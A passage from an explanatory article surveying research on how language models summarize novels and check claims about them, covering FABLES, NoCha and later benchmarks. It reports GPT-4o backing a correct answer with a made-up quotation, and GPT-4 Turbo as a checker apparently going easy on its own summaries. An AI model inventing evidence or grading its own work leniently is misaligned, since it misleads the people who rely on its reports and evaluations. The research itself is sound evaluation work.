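| Vague or generic claims | 0% | 23.1% | 3.9% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Praise for being comprehensive | 54.2% | 30.8% | 38.5% | 15.4% | 34.6% |

Overall, readers complained of omissions in about 70% of the summaries and of wrong order in just under half. Each model has only 24 to 26 summaries, so one summary changes that model's percentage by about four points.

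A model's faithfulness score is a poor guide to how much the model leaves out. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had nearly equal scores, but readers complained of omissions in 17 of GPT-4's summaries and 21 of GPT-4 Turbo's. Mixtral was the least faithful of the five models, yet it did as well as GPT-4 on omissions. Length may explain part of this, since summaries from Mixtral and GPT-4 averaged 27.5 and 26.2 claims, compared with 21.7 for GPT-4 Turbo. But Claude's summaries averaged only 22.9 claims and had the fewest complaints, so Claude was probably better at choosing what to include.

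The true number of omissions is probably higher than readers reported. They knew to mention major omissions but had no checklist of events to look for. Their comments ranged from 6 to 823 tokens, and the shortest can't have listed everything that was missing. Kim and colleagues therefore recorded only whether a comment mentioned each kind of omission, not how many omissions it listed.

A 450-word summary has to leave out nearly everything in a novel, and people disagree about what it should keep. Only one reader judged the summaries of each book, so the figures partly reflect individual taste. Readers also noted omissions in summaries they liked. One called a summary of *Weyward* good but said it left out Violet drinking a tea that causes an abortion.

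### Five kinds of omission

The researchers divided the omissions into five types. The ranges run from the least affected model to the most affected:

| What was missing | Share of summaries | Example from a comment |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 33% to 65% | Alex almost drowns near the start of *The Guest* |
| Details | 17% to 38% | Carver and Roman are the same person in *Divine Rivals* |
| Characters | 4% to 23% | Alma, Thomas and Marion are the main antagonists in *She Is a Haunting* |
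| Themes | 4% to 19% | Water, pools and beaches recur as metaphors |
| Relationships | 8% to 15% | Clover and Amos, the Desert King, are mates in *Viciously Yours* |

The types don't show how serious an omission is. Carver's identity counts as a detail, although the reader called it "a huge plot point".

Some omissions also make the remaining claims hard to understand. Claude's summary of *Viciously Yours* left out that people believe Amelia is human, which the reader said sets up the events of the story. Another reader wrote of a GPT-4 summary whose claims were mostly true, "If I hadn't read the book, I would not understand this summary."

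### Events in the wrong order

In the romance *You, Again*, Josh and Radhya open a pop-up, then there is a run through the city, and then Ari proposes. One reader found a GPT-4 summary of the book largely factual but complained that it put these events in the wrong order. A person judging the summary's claims one at a time could accept all of them despite this error.

The right order isn't always clear, because a summary sometimes can't follow both the order in which things happen and the order in which the book tells them. *Weyward* moves back and forth between three women's stories, and GPT-4 Turbo summarized each story separately. The reader mentioned the difference but didn't seem to mind, since each story was in order.

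Complaints about order were less common for the two models with large chunks (33% and 36%) than for the three with small chunks (46% to 62%). Repeated merging may have put some events out of order, but the models also differed in other ways.

Newer models seem to keep events in order about as well as people do. Hicke and colleagues compared nine models' summaries of 150 old novels with the plot summaries on Wikipedia. They had a model match each sentence to the chapters it describes, then measured how closely the summary followed chapter order, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The Wikipedia summaries scored 0.70, so people also depart from chapter order. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.73 and GPT 5.4 scored 0.62.

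These scores include summaries that the models wrote from only the title and the author's name. When the models had the full text, only two small ones, Qwen 2.5 and GLM 4, consistently wrote less linear summaries than the Wikipedia authors. But unlike the readers, the measure can't distinguish a sensible rearrangement from a mistake.

### Acknowledgements, interviews and social media accounts

Kim and colleagues left the front and back matter in the books, reasoning that a good model should be able to tell it apart from the story. One of the researchers judged that it had affected 19.2% of the summaries from both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, 23.1% from GPT-4 Turbo and 34.6% from Mixtral.

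In the mildest cases, the summaries are accurate but go off topic. Mixtral's summary of *Divine Rivals* ends with the author thanking her literary agent, film agent, editors and cover designer. GPT-4's summary of *You, Again* devotes several sentences to an interview printed after the novel, including the author's fondness for tequila and a subplot she cut.

In other cases, the summary gave a character a name that isn't in the book. One reader explained that the book had no character called Clair, and that the claims about "Clair" were true of Charlie.

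GPT-4 Turbo's summary of *Six Scorched Roses*, a fantasy romance by Carissa Broadbent about Lilith and Vale, described four modern city-dwellers who are not in the novel but whose stories supposedly run "parallel to Lilith and Vale's journey". Alex is an Instagram influencer, Jordan makes TikTok videos, Sam is a political activist on Twitter, and Taylor uses Facebook for business and family. The model invented them from a brief mention of the author's social media accounts at the end of the book. The reader objected that the story is "not even based on a modern world".

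Hierarchical merging probably made this worse. The novel would have fitted easily into one of GPT-4 Turbo's chunks, but the account names may have ended up in a second chunk, as the last short piece of *The Guest* probably did for Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 Turbo would then have merged a summary of the whole novel with a summary of a few account names, as if both were parts of the same story.

Claude twice refused to merge its summaries, and Kim and colleagues preferred these refusals to an invented plot. They reported that back matter affected none of Claude's summaries. Counting the two refusals as affected would raise the figure to 2 out of 26 (7.7%), still the lowest.

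### Too much about the ending

Readers also said that at least 20% of Claude's summaries and 7.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's dwelt on the end of the story itself. In Claude's summary of *Divine Rivals*, ten of the 22 claims concern the attack on Avalon Bluff and its aftermath. A reader complained that a GPT-4 Turbo summary "misses plot points that happen in the beginning of the book".

Kim and colleagues suspect that Claude and GPT-4 Turbo had trouble with long inputs, since they often received the whole book at once. The evidence is thin, because the percentages amount to about five summaries from Claude and two from GPT-4 Turbo. A reader also complained that a Mixtral summary put too much weight on the last part of a book, even though Mixtral worked with chunks of only 2,048 tokens.

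*On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found a related pattern in model-written summaries of scientific papers and groups of news articles. An automatic checker scored each summary sentence against every section or article and kept the best score. In four of the six collections, sentences about the middle tended to be less faithful than those about the beginning or end.

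This seems to conflict with the FABLES comments, in which the beginning suffered. Length may explain the difference. Most of the inputs were under 8,000 words, but one collection averaged about 88,000 words, close to the length of a FABLES novel. GPT-4o's summaries of that collection were 84.6% faithful when the most important documents came last, 66.5% when they were in the middle and 62.7% when they came first, which is consistent with the FABLES readers' comments.

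The two studies measured different things, though. Wan and colleagues removed the effect of coverage, so a summary with one accurate sentence about the middle would score well even if it left out the rest. Their checker was also weak, with a balanced accuracy of 63% against human labels, where guessing would give 50%. Deng and colleagues found more direct evidence that models miss the middle of novels. Answers to questions about 16 recent novels left out more when the material came from the middle.

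Wan and colleagues also tried to correct the bias. Telling GPT-4o to focus on the beginning or the end helped with that part, but it often didn't follow instructions to focus on the middle. Hierarchical merging produced less faithful summaries than giving the model everything at once. If the same is true of novels, some of the errors in FABLES came from the merging. Kim and colleagues did not have any model summarize the same book both with and without merging, so we can't tell from FABLES.

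The bias towards endings has persisted in newer models. Hicke and colleagues found that the average sentence in a Wikipedia summary describes a point 54% of the way through the novel, compared with 57% for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average difference is small, but GPT 5.4's summaries have a noticeable spike in sentences about the very end of the novel. The bias was stronger in larger models and when models had the full text rather than only the title and author.

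Coverage has improved more clearly, at least in the best models. Wikipedia summaries skip 22% of chapters, GPT 5.4 skips 17%, Gemini 3.1 Pro skips 24%, and the other seven models skip between 29% and 45%. GPT 5.4's summaries are also longer than Wikipedia's, at about 1,190 tokens compared with 990, which makes it easier to mention every chapter. The FABLES summaries averaged 594 tokens.

We can't tell from these figures whether readers would complain less today. Hicke and colleagues used famous old novels and no hired readers, and the model that matched sentences to chapters made mistakes. *LongNovel* doesn't provide that evidence either, because its scoring is designed not to count over-simplified summaries as false. A summary can also mention a chapter but omit what matters in it. For example, a summary of *Divine Rivals* could describe every chapter in which Iris receives a letter from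 Carver and still leave out that Carver and Roman are the same person.

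## Automatic checkers measured against the readers

An automatic checker is a language model that judges claims in place of human readers. If one could judge claims as well as readers do, nobody would need to hire readers. In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested two, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, on claims that the FABLES readers had already judged, and counted how often the models' verdicts matched the readers'.

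The researchers used seven of the 26 books: *Yellowface*, *Pet*, *She Is a Haunting*, *Six Scorched Roses*, *Viciously Yours*, *Only for the Week* and *Sorrow and Bliss*. Each is under 125,000 tokens, short enough to fit into one request, and had at least one claim about it marked unfaithful. The readers had marked 654 claims about these books as faithful and 69 as unfaithful. The researchers left out 143 claims that the readers had called partly supported or impossible to verify. This made the test easier than checking a real summary, where nobody knows in advance which claims are clear-cut.

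### Four kinds of evidence

Each request contained some text, one claim, and the question of whether the claim was true or false based on the text. The models saw no worked examples, and the instructions did not ask them to reason before answering. The text was one of the following:

- nothing at all, to find out how far a model could get by guessing or from memory
- the quotations that the reader had collected for that claim
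- five passages of up to 256 tokens each, which a search formula called BM25 picked out because they shared the most words with the claim, with rare words counting for more
- the entire book

The five passages totaled at most 1,280 tokens, a little over 1% of an average book in this group. GPT-4 Turbo judged the claims with all four kinds of evidence, while Claude 3 Opus judged them only with the entire book.

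### Precision, recall and F1

With the entire book, Claude's verdicts compared with the readers' as follows:

| | Claude rejected the claim | Claude accepted the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader marked it unfaithful | 41 | 28 | 69 |
| Reader marked it faithful | 31 | 623 | 654 |
| Total | 72 | 651 | 723 |

Claude agreed with the readers on 664 of the 723 claims, an accuracy of 91.8%. This is only slightly better than a program that accepts every claim, which would be right 654 times, or 90.5% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo, with an accuracy of 87.7%, did worse than this program.

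Accuracy is a poor measure here because errors are rare. Precision and recall look only at how a checker handles the errors:

precision = unfaithful claims rejected ÷ all claims rejected

recall = unfaithful claims rejected ÷ all unfaithful claims

Claude's precision was 41 ÷ 72, or 0.57, so more than four in ten of its rejections were false alarms. Its recall was 41 ÷ 69, or 0.59. A checker can easily do well on one of these at the expense of the other. If it rejects everything, its recall is perfect, and if it rejects only the most blatant error, its precision probably is. F1 combines the two in a way that stays low unless both are high:

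F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Claude's F1 is 2 × 0.57 × 0.59 ÷ (0.57 + 0.59), or 0.58. The program that accepts everything has zero recall, so its F1 is also zero. One that rejects everything gets 0.17, because its recall is 1 but its precision is only 69 ÷ 723.

F1 can also be calculated for the faithful claims, by counting correct acceptances instead of correct rejections. The table gives both:

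| Evidence | Checker | F1, faithful claims | F1, unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.305 | 0.167 |
| Readers' quotations | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.675 | 0.259 |
| Five passages | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.779 | 0.249 |
| Entire book | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.932 | 0.386 |
| Entire book | Claude 3 Opus | 0.955 | 0.582 |

Without any text from the book, GPT-4 Turbo was no better at finding errors than a program that rejects every claim. Giving it the quotations or the five passages helped only a little. Kim and colleagues also ran these two cheaper versions on all 26 books. The scores for unfaithful claims were similar, 0.259 with quotations and 0.215 with passages, so the seven books were not unusually hard.

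Six of the seven books came out before Claude's training data ended. Learning about them in training would probably have helped Claude, so contamination is unlikely to explain its low score.

### Why good quotations made a poor checker

The quotations helped surprisingly little, considering that people who knew the book had chosen them for exactly these claims. With only the quotations, GPT-4 Turbo erred mainly by rejecting faithful claims. Depending on the book, it rejected 69% to 100% of the unfaithful claims but accepted only 34% to 68% of the faithful ones.

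The quotations often lacked the context that an outsider needs. Suppose the claim is that Ines, in the imaginary Titanic novel, finds her sister in Chicago, and the reader quotes "She opened the door, and there she was." Anyone who has finished the book will recognize the scene. But the quotation doesn't show who opened the door or in which city, so a model that has only this sentence rejects a true claim.

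The length of the quotations fits this explanation. Across all the books, they averaged 244 tokens for claims GPT-4 Turbo accepted and 149 for those it rejected. But this is weak evidence, because readers may also have had less to quote when a claim was false.

The five passages were longer, at about 1,140 tokens in total, but a few passages are often not enough to check a claim about a whole novel. Longer passages improved the results, but using the entire book worked better.

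### The errors that Claude missed

The checkers still accepted unfaithful claims when they had the whole book. Claude accepted 28 of the 69, and 75% of the ones it accepted needed indirect reasoning. The share for GPT-4 Turbo was 73%.

Roughly 43 of the 69 errors in these books (62.8%) required indirect reasoning. Claude therefore missed about half of the errors that needed it and about a quarter of the others. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few claims it could partly be chance.

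Kim and colleagues also sorted Claude's mistakes by subject. The largest groups were claims about something other than the story (23.1%), claims that required common sense (20.5%) and confusions between characters (12.8%).

Adding a second model would not have helped much. GPT-4 Turbo also accepted 24 of the 28 errors that Claude accepted, so rejecting every claim that either model rejected would have caught only four more errors, and GPT-4 Turbo would have added false alarms of its own.

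### What a checker does to a ranking

A checker that makes mistakes could still be useful for comparing models if it made them equally often for every model's summaries. The two checkers in this experiment did not. The table shows what share of each model's claims the readers and the checkers rejected, calculated from the counts that Kim and colleagues published for the seven books:

| Summaries by | Claims | Rejected by readers | Rejected by Claude 3 Opus | Rejected by GPT-4 Turbo |
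|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 141 | 0.7% | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4 | 163 | 6.7% | 11.7% | 16.0% |
| Mixtral | 162 | 11.1% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 124 | 13.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 133 | 16.5% | 15.0% | 13.5% |

With GPT-4 Turbo as the checker, GPT-4 Turbo's own summaries would have ranked first, although the readers ranked them second to last. It caught three of the 17 errors among its own 124 claims, compared with nearly half of the errors in the other models' summaries. It rejected none of its own correct claims.

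This looks like leniency towards its own writing, but the checker may simply have repeated an earlier mistake. GPT-4 Turbo had invented a storyline about social media for *Six Scorched Roses*, one of the seven books, from the account names at the back, and the checker received those names too. Either way, it is risky to have a model judge its own summaries.

Claude as the checker agreed with the readers about the best and the worst summaries, but moved GPT-4 from second place to fourth.

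### Could the readers have been wrong?

All these scores measure agreement with the readers' verdicts, some of which are probably wrong. When Claude rejected a claim that a reader had accepted, it may have found an error the reader had missed. Kim and colleagues do not report asking a new reader to settle the 59 disagreements, so we don't know how often this happened.

Scoring a person in the same way helps show how much this matters. Of the 115 claims that had two readers, both rejected about 10, and they disagreed on about 10 more. If we treat one reader's verdicts as the truth and score the other reader's against them, precision and recall are each about 10 ÷ 15, and F1 is 0.67, not far above Claude's 0.58.

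The comparison favors Claude, though, because the 115 claims included partly supported ones, which Claude did not have to judge. A person would score much higher on claims as clear-cut as those in NoCha.

Mistakes by the readers could also have lowered Claude's score. If 10 of its 31 false alarms were real errors that the readers had missed, its F1 would rise to 0.68. If all 31 were, its precision would be perfect, but it would still have missed 28 of 100 errors, and its F1 would be 0.84. The readers may also have been too harsh on some of those 28, though most did not depend on subjective judgment and only two did. The readers' mistakes could therefore explain a good part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

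Other tests of checkers have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues note that popular test collections such as AggreFact reuse labels from older studies. At least 6% of AggreFact's labels are wrong, according to earlier work cited in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (Zhong and Litman, 2025).

### Later tests on long documents

Two larger studies from 2025 compared checkers with human labels on long documents. Neither used FABLES, and "long" meant something different in both.

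Zhong and Litman compared 11 checkers on four collections of summaries of texts such as government reports, medical papers, meetings and short stories. The longest sources averaged about 7,500 words, or about 8% of the length of an average FABLES novel.

False alarms were the main weakness here too. In one collection of 5,299 summary sentences, people had marked 392 as containing an error. The three checkers the researchers examined in detail each rejected more than 900 sentences, and over 75% of the sentences they rejected were correct. FineSurE, which prompts a language model to judge each sentence and name the type of error, was the best at finding errors. It caught about 285 of the 392 but rejected 1,129 sentences in all. Its recall was 0.73, its precision 0.25 and its F1 about 0.37.

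The checkers also did much worse on summaries from newer models. For summaries by systems that predate large language models, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.54 with people's scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1, the correlation was 0.02. Gemini's correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.14, but Gemini was the only checker whose correlation with people was still statistically significant on the newer summaries.

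Zhong and Litman think the remaining errors have become subtler. In one of their examples, a science fiction story opens with Starrett Blade trapped by a notorious space pirate. GPT-3.5's summary calls Blade a space pirate too, but later parts of the story show that he hunts pirates. Only two of the checkers detected the error. The drop may also have a statistical cause. If nearly all the summaries are almost free of errors, their scores hardly differ, and even a good checker will correlate weakly with people's scores.

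Wan and colleagues needed a checker for their study of neglected middles, so they tested GPT-4o and MiniCheck, a smaller specialized model, on eight collections with human labels. The average source length in these collections ranged from about 770 to 7,600 words. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful summaries a checker accepts and the share of unfaithful ones it rejects. Guessing gives 50%, however rare the errors are.

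With the full source, GPT-4o averaged 64.1%. It did better on short stories, at 76.7%, but that figure comes from only 40 summaries by older systems. Rearranging a collection of news articles that had no natural order changed its balanced accuracy by up to 7.8 percentage points.

Wan and colleagues therefore recommend checking each sentence against one document at a time. This works if one document is enough to support the sentence. If a claim about a novel depends on several distant chapters, this method would cause the same false alarms as the readers' quotations did.

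On FABLES, Claude's balanced accuracy works out at 77% and GPT-4 Turbo's at 67%. Kim and colleagues had the models judge single, clear-cut claims, whereas in these eight collections one error could make a whole summary unfaithful. The scores therefore don't show that novels are easier to check than news.

### Newer checkers on the same novels

*VeriTrail*, from May 2025, comes closest to repeating the FABLES experiment. Metropolitansky and Larson, two researchers at Microsoft, extracted 734 claims from their new summaries of 22 FABLES books. They labelled a claim faithful if it only restated something that a reader had accepted, which covered 48% of the claims. They judged the rest themselves, so every error label in this collection is from the researchers rather than a reader.

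Their own method works backwards through the intermediate summaries:

1. A model looks for evidence for the claim in the summaries that went into the final one, and picks out the relevant sentences.
2. It decides whether these sentences fully support the claim.
3. If they do, it moves on to the texts from which those particular summaries were made. If they don't, it moves on to the sources of everything it has just checked, in case it overlooked something.
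4. It continues until it reaches the book itself, or until it has rejected the claim a set number of times in a row.

The table compares this with simpler methods. F1 is calculated from the published precision and recall for claims that the book did not fully support.

| Checker | Evidence | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Working backwards, stopping after three rejections | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
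| GPT-4o | Working backwards, stopping after one rejection | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 15 retrieved chunks | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Entire book | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Entire book | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The first two rows show how a checker can trade precision for recall. A checker that stops at the first rejection catches more errors, but it also rejects many faithful claims for which a second check would have found support.

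Retrieved chunks gave better results than the entire book in this test, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues had found. The amount of text probably explains much of the difference. Fifteen chunks of about 2,000 tokens make up roughly a quarter of an average book in the collection, while the five BM25 passages made up about 1%. The search also matched chunks by meaning instead of by shared words. But GPT-4o read the retrieved chunks while two other models read the entire books, so the test doesn't show how GPT-4o would have done with an entire book.

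An F1 of 0.73 is well above the 0.58 from 2024, but the two are not directly comparable because the claims and labels are different. The method also works best for someone who has kept all the intermediate summaries, and a person with only the novel and the finished summary can't trace errors this way.

The newest results on novels come from *LongNovel*, published in August 2026, which tests whether checkers can tell if a whole summary contains errors. Its longest texts have about 100,000 tokens. On 100 summaries of these texts, half of them with errors, DeepSeek-v4-flash reached a balanced accuracy of 83%, compared with 74% for GPT-5.2-chat and 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek-v4-flash did no worse with 100,000 tokens than with 16,000, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 76% to 67%. Asking Claude to reason step by step raised its score on the longest texts to 75%. A majority vote of all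 three models was no better than DeepSeek-v4-flash alone.

On the longest texts, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 48%, no better than guessing. Training on other examples from the collection raised its score to 76%. Some of this gain may come from learning what the collection's inserted errors look like, which would not help with the errors that models make on their own.

These scores can't be converted to an F1 on FABLES, because half the summaries in *LongNovel* have errors. Suppose a checker correctly judged 83% of both the faithful and the unfaithful claims in the seven FABLES books. It would catch 57 of the 69 errors but also reject 111 faithful claims, and its F1 would be 0.48. Claude 3 Opus had a higher F1 in 2024, despite a lower balanced accuracy.

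As of December 2026, there seems to be no published test of a 2025 or 2026 model against the FABLES readers' verdicts. The F1 of 0.58 describes one model from early 2024 that had to answer "true" or "false" immediately, so it does not show the limit of what checkers can do now. Current models can reason at length before they answer, which might help most with the errors that need indirect reasoning. The experiment would be simple to repeat because the claims and verdicts are public, but that also means a newer model may have learned the answers in training.

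## Readers as writers of true and false test claims

The test of automatic checkers on FABLES included only 69 unfaithful claims, 22 from GPT-3.5 Turbo and one from Claude 3 Opus. Better summarizers would produce even fewer such claims.

For NoCha (short for "a novel challenge"), Karpinska and colleagues had readers write a true claim about a novel and then a false one about the same event or character. Half of the claims are therefore false, so a program that accepts every claim no longer looks accurate. Reviewers can also check a pair more easily than a claim on its own.

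The 23 readers were 18 freelancers and five volunteers, three of them members of the research team. They wrote 1,001 pairs about 67 books, about 15 per book. Thirty-three of the books came out in 2023, 30 came out in 2024, and four are classic novels. The books average about 127,000 tokens, and the longest has 336,000. A typical claim has 18 words.

To learn the task, readers wrote true counterparts to false claims that models had written, some of them from FABLES. The researchers kept the pairs that passed review, and about 30% of all pairs contain one claim written by a model.

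### A pair from *The Tainted Cup*

The NoCha project page gives an example pair of claims about *The Tainted Cup*, a fantasy mystery by Robert Jackson Bennett. A reagents key turns up in a wooden chest belonging to a woman named Rona, and Nusis, an Apoth (roughly an apothecary), tries to work out what type of portal it opens. In the true claim she can't do this despite her skills, while in the false claim her skills allow her to. The claims are otherwise nearly identical.

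The reader who wrote the pair explained that the reagents key is the cure for a kind of poisoning, not an actual key, which is why Nusis can't find out what it opens. Someone could perhaps label both claims correctly from the scene in which she fails, but would need the later revelation to understand her failure.

Karpinska and colleagues describe how one model got this pair wrong by rejecting both claims. Its explanation for rejecting the true claim was that the key had not come from Rona's chest. Its explanation for rejecting the false claim did not include this objection, although the chest appears in both claims. If the researchers had tested only the false claim, the model would have received full credit.

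The pair has a weakness, though, because both claims presuppose that the object opens a portal. The instructions were to answer "false" if any part of a statement was false, so a model that got the twist right could reject the true claim because there is no portal. The intended meaning is obvious to someone who sees both claims, but the models judged each one separately.

### Credit only for both claims

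NoCha's main score is pair accuracy:

pair accuracy = pairs with both labels correct ÷ pairs judged

Chance accuracy on pairs is 25%, because someone who flips a coin for each claim gets both claims in a pair right with probability 0.5 × 0.5. Someone who answers "true" every time gets half of the claims right but scores zero on pairs.

In 2024, models received the whole book and one claim, and had to explain their reasoning before answering. GPT-4o did best. It labelled 77.5% of the true claims and 75.9% of the false ones correctly, but got both right in only 55.8% of pairs. The published counts also make it possible to calculate what happened in the other pairs:

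| Model, 2024 | True claims right | False claims right | Both right | Accepted both | Rejected both | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 75.9% | 55.8% | 21.7% | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.2% | 64.7% | 49.4% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.3% | 83.5% | 41.0% | 14.3% | 42.5% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.2% | 78.8% | 40.2% | 17.0% | 38.6% | 4.2% |

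When the models got a pair wrong, they nearly always gave both claims the same label rather than reversing them. Claude 3 Opus tended to label both true, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo tended to label both false. Only GPT-4o had no clear tendency, but it still failed to tell the two claims apart in more than 40% of pairs.

These habits explain how a model can score below chance. All five freely downloadable models did, scoring between 3.9% and 22.5%.

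The models were scored on different sets of books, because some novels were too long for some of them, and Google's two Gemini models refused to label about half of the claims, probably for copyright reasons. On the 354 pairs that all six commercial models labeled, GPT-4o still led with 58.2%, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 50.8% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 48.3%.

Claude 3 Opus caught a similar share of the false claims in NoCha (65%) and FABLES (59%), but it accepted only 82% of the true claims in NoCha, compared with 95% of the faithful claims from summaries in FABLES. Readers may write true claims that are harder to confirm than those in a typical summary. The two tests also used different books and instructions, so the comparison is rough.

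### How much of the book a pair needs

Karpinska and colleagues paid people to estimate how much of the book someone would need in order to judge a pair. The sample had 121 pairs from eight books. The table shows their estimates and the average pair accuracy of the commercial models:

| Text needed | Share of pairs | Number of pairs | Models' pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 15 | 59.8% |
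| One longer passage | 39.7% | 48 | 47.6% |
| The whole book | 47.9% | 58 | 41.6% |

The order is as expected, but the evidence is limited. The top row depends on 15 pairs, and the six-point difference between the other two rows could be chance. People are also poor at estimating how much of a text someone needs to read to answer a question, as QuALITY found with much shorter texts.

The top row is still surprising because models were supposed to be able to find a single sentence in a long text already. In the popular "needle in a haystack" test, researchers hide an unrelated sentence in a long document and ask the model about it. GPT-4 Turbo found it every time in texts of 128,000 tokens. The hidden sentence is probably easier to find than a sentence from a novel because it doesn't fit the text around it.

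A comparison using short stories gives better evidence that the amount of text matters. Karpinska and colleagues tested models on claims about individual stories from four collections, giving them either the story alone or the entire collection (about 129,000 tokens on average). The claims were the same both times, so their difficulty could not explain a change in accuracy. Claude 3 Opus's pair accuracy was up to 44.5 percentage points lower with the entire collection. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had smaller drops, and the Gemini models changed little.

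Scores also varied with the kind of novel. The commercial models averaged 56.4% on historical fiction, 46.8% on contemporary fiction and 38.8% on fantasy and other speculative fiction. Length can't fully explain this, because the historical novels were longer than the contemporary ones. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models can draw on their knowledge of the real world when a story is set there, which doesn't help them with the details of an invented world.

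### Correct labels with wrong explanations

Three of the researchers checked the models' explanations for seven books they had read themselves. They looked only at claims that a model had labelled correctly, 293 cases across five models. In 95 of these, or about a third, the explanation was wrong:

| Model | Wrong explanations among correct labels |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 13 of 77 (16.9%) |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 69 (21.7%) |
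| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13 of 46 (28.3%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 27 of 60 (45.0%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27 of 41 (65.9%) |

Some of these mistakes would make a model fail the pair. In one false claim about Nora Roberts's *Inheritance*, Owen Poole is the cousin of a man named Trey and gets involved in solving a mystery. The part about the mystery is true, but Owen is the cousin of Sonya, the heroine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not in the table, correctly rejected the claim but objected to the part about the mystery. If the true claim also mentions the mystery, the model would reject it for the same reason.

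A model can get credit for a pair of claims even if it supports both answers with invented evidence. For example, GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim that Grace, in Laura McHugh's *Safe and Sound*, calls a man named Levi to help her get rid of a body. It correctly identified his brother Tyson as the person she called, but supported this with a made-up quotation in which Tyson grabs her by the neck. Its pair accuracy of 55.8% therefore probably overstates how often it had a sound reason for both answers.

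In 2025, Yu and colleagues found the same problem with newer models in PRELUDE, their test with invented prequels. On a sample of 100 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answering from memory, chose the right answer about 69% of the time, but it both chose the right answer and gave valid reasons only 43% of the time. People who knew the books scored 82% and 79%.

### Scores since 2024

Pham and colleagues report that by early 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview led the NoCha ranking with 67.4%. It was one of the first models to reason at length before answering, and it beat GPT-4o by almost 12 percentage points. It was still far behind people, who judged 97.4% of single claims correctly. That is equivalent to about 95% of pairs if each of their four mistakes was in a different pair.

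The NoCha team added 164 pairs about 13 more books in November 2024. Because most of the claims are private, other researchers have to ask the team to run a new model on the full test. They can freely use only the small public sample about classic novels.

In August 2025, Yu and colleagues reported a best score of 80.2% on single claims for language models on this public sample. Guessing gives 50% and people get 97%, so models had covered about two thirds of the distance between guessing and human performance. Yu and colleagues wrote that models had "largely conquered" the sample, which is a stronger claim than their figures support.

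GPT-4o scored 80.2% without any text from the books, and 73.8% when Yu and colleagues gave it the 20 most relevant passages. A model that judges 80.2% of single claims correctly would get both claims right in about 60% to 80% of pairs. On the full collection, GPT-4o got only 55.8% of pairs right when given the whole book.

Memorization is the most likely explanation, given how well models tend to answer questions about the classics. The claims in the public sample may also be easier, so memorization may not explain the whole difference. But a test that GPT-4o can mostly pass without the books can't show that models have learned to check claims against a long text. The 67.4% on the private claims is better evidence of progress, because nearly all of those books were new when readers wrote about them.

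### Novel-length questions in 2026

The most recent results come from tests that ask questions about novels instead of presenting claims. In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models write questions about 77 English and 26 Chinese novels. The English novels average more than 250,000 tokens, about twice the length of a NoCha book.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote the questions from a plot summary, taken from Wikipedia or its Chinese counterpart Baidu Baike, and matching passages from the novel. The summary let it write questions about connections it might have missed with the book alone. A model taking the test gets only the novel.

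Du and colleagues then removed most of the questions in three steps:

1. A model with web search looked for confirmation of each answer, and the researchers dropped any question without it.
2. They dropped questions whose keywords had very few search results compared with others about the same novel.
3. They had four leading models answer without the book, and dropped every question that any of them got right.

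Of 11,584 questions, 1,124 remained, and the third step removed most of the rest. No model answered more than 11.7% of the remaining questions correctly without the book. The researchers checked 100 questions by hand and found 95 fully correct.

Given the whole novel, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 79.6% correctly, and its accuracy did not fall as the books got longer. GPT-4.1 scored 72.1%, close behind Google's two best results. When models instead searched the novel several times and worked from the passages they found, Claude Opus 4 scored highest, at 64.8%.

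These scores can't be compared with pair accuracy. SagaScale questions have open answers, so guessing gains almost nothing. But the questions are likely to stay close to the main plot, because they come from encyclopedia summaries and need an answer that someone has put online. The third step has the usual weakness of a closed-book test, since a partial memory of a novel can still help a model that has the text.

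*MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 37 of the SagaScale questions. GLM-5.3, a freely available Chinese model, scored 75.7% with the full novel and 91.9% when it searched the novel instead. GPT-5.5 scored 51.4% with the full text, but its context window in this test was 232,000 tokens, too small for many of these books.

The 91.9% is 34 questions out of 37, so it is very rough. SagaScale has been public since January 2026, and its filter against memorized answers used models from 2025. On all 4,708 questions that Zhang and colleagues took from four collections about books, GLM-5.3 scored 74.3% with the full text and 69.3% by searching. Models from 2026 can therefore answer most questions about a novel but still miss about a quarter.

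### Claims written from chapter outlines

Hiring readers limits the size of these tests. In *Too Long, Didn't Model*, Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues also attribute the small scale of existing tests on novels to the cost of annotating long texts by hand. CLIPPER, a 2025 method by Pham and colleagues, avoids that cost by having models write the pairs of true and false claims.

Its central idea is to shorten the book first. Pham and colleagues used 479 old novels from Project Gutenberg, averaging about 90,000 tokens:

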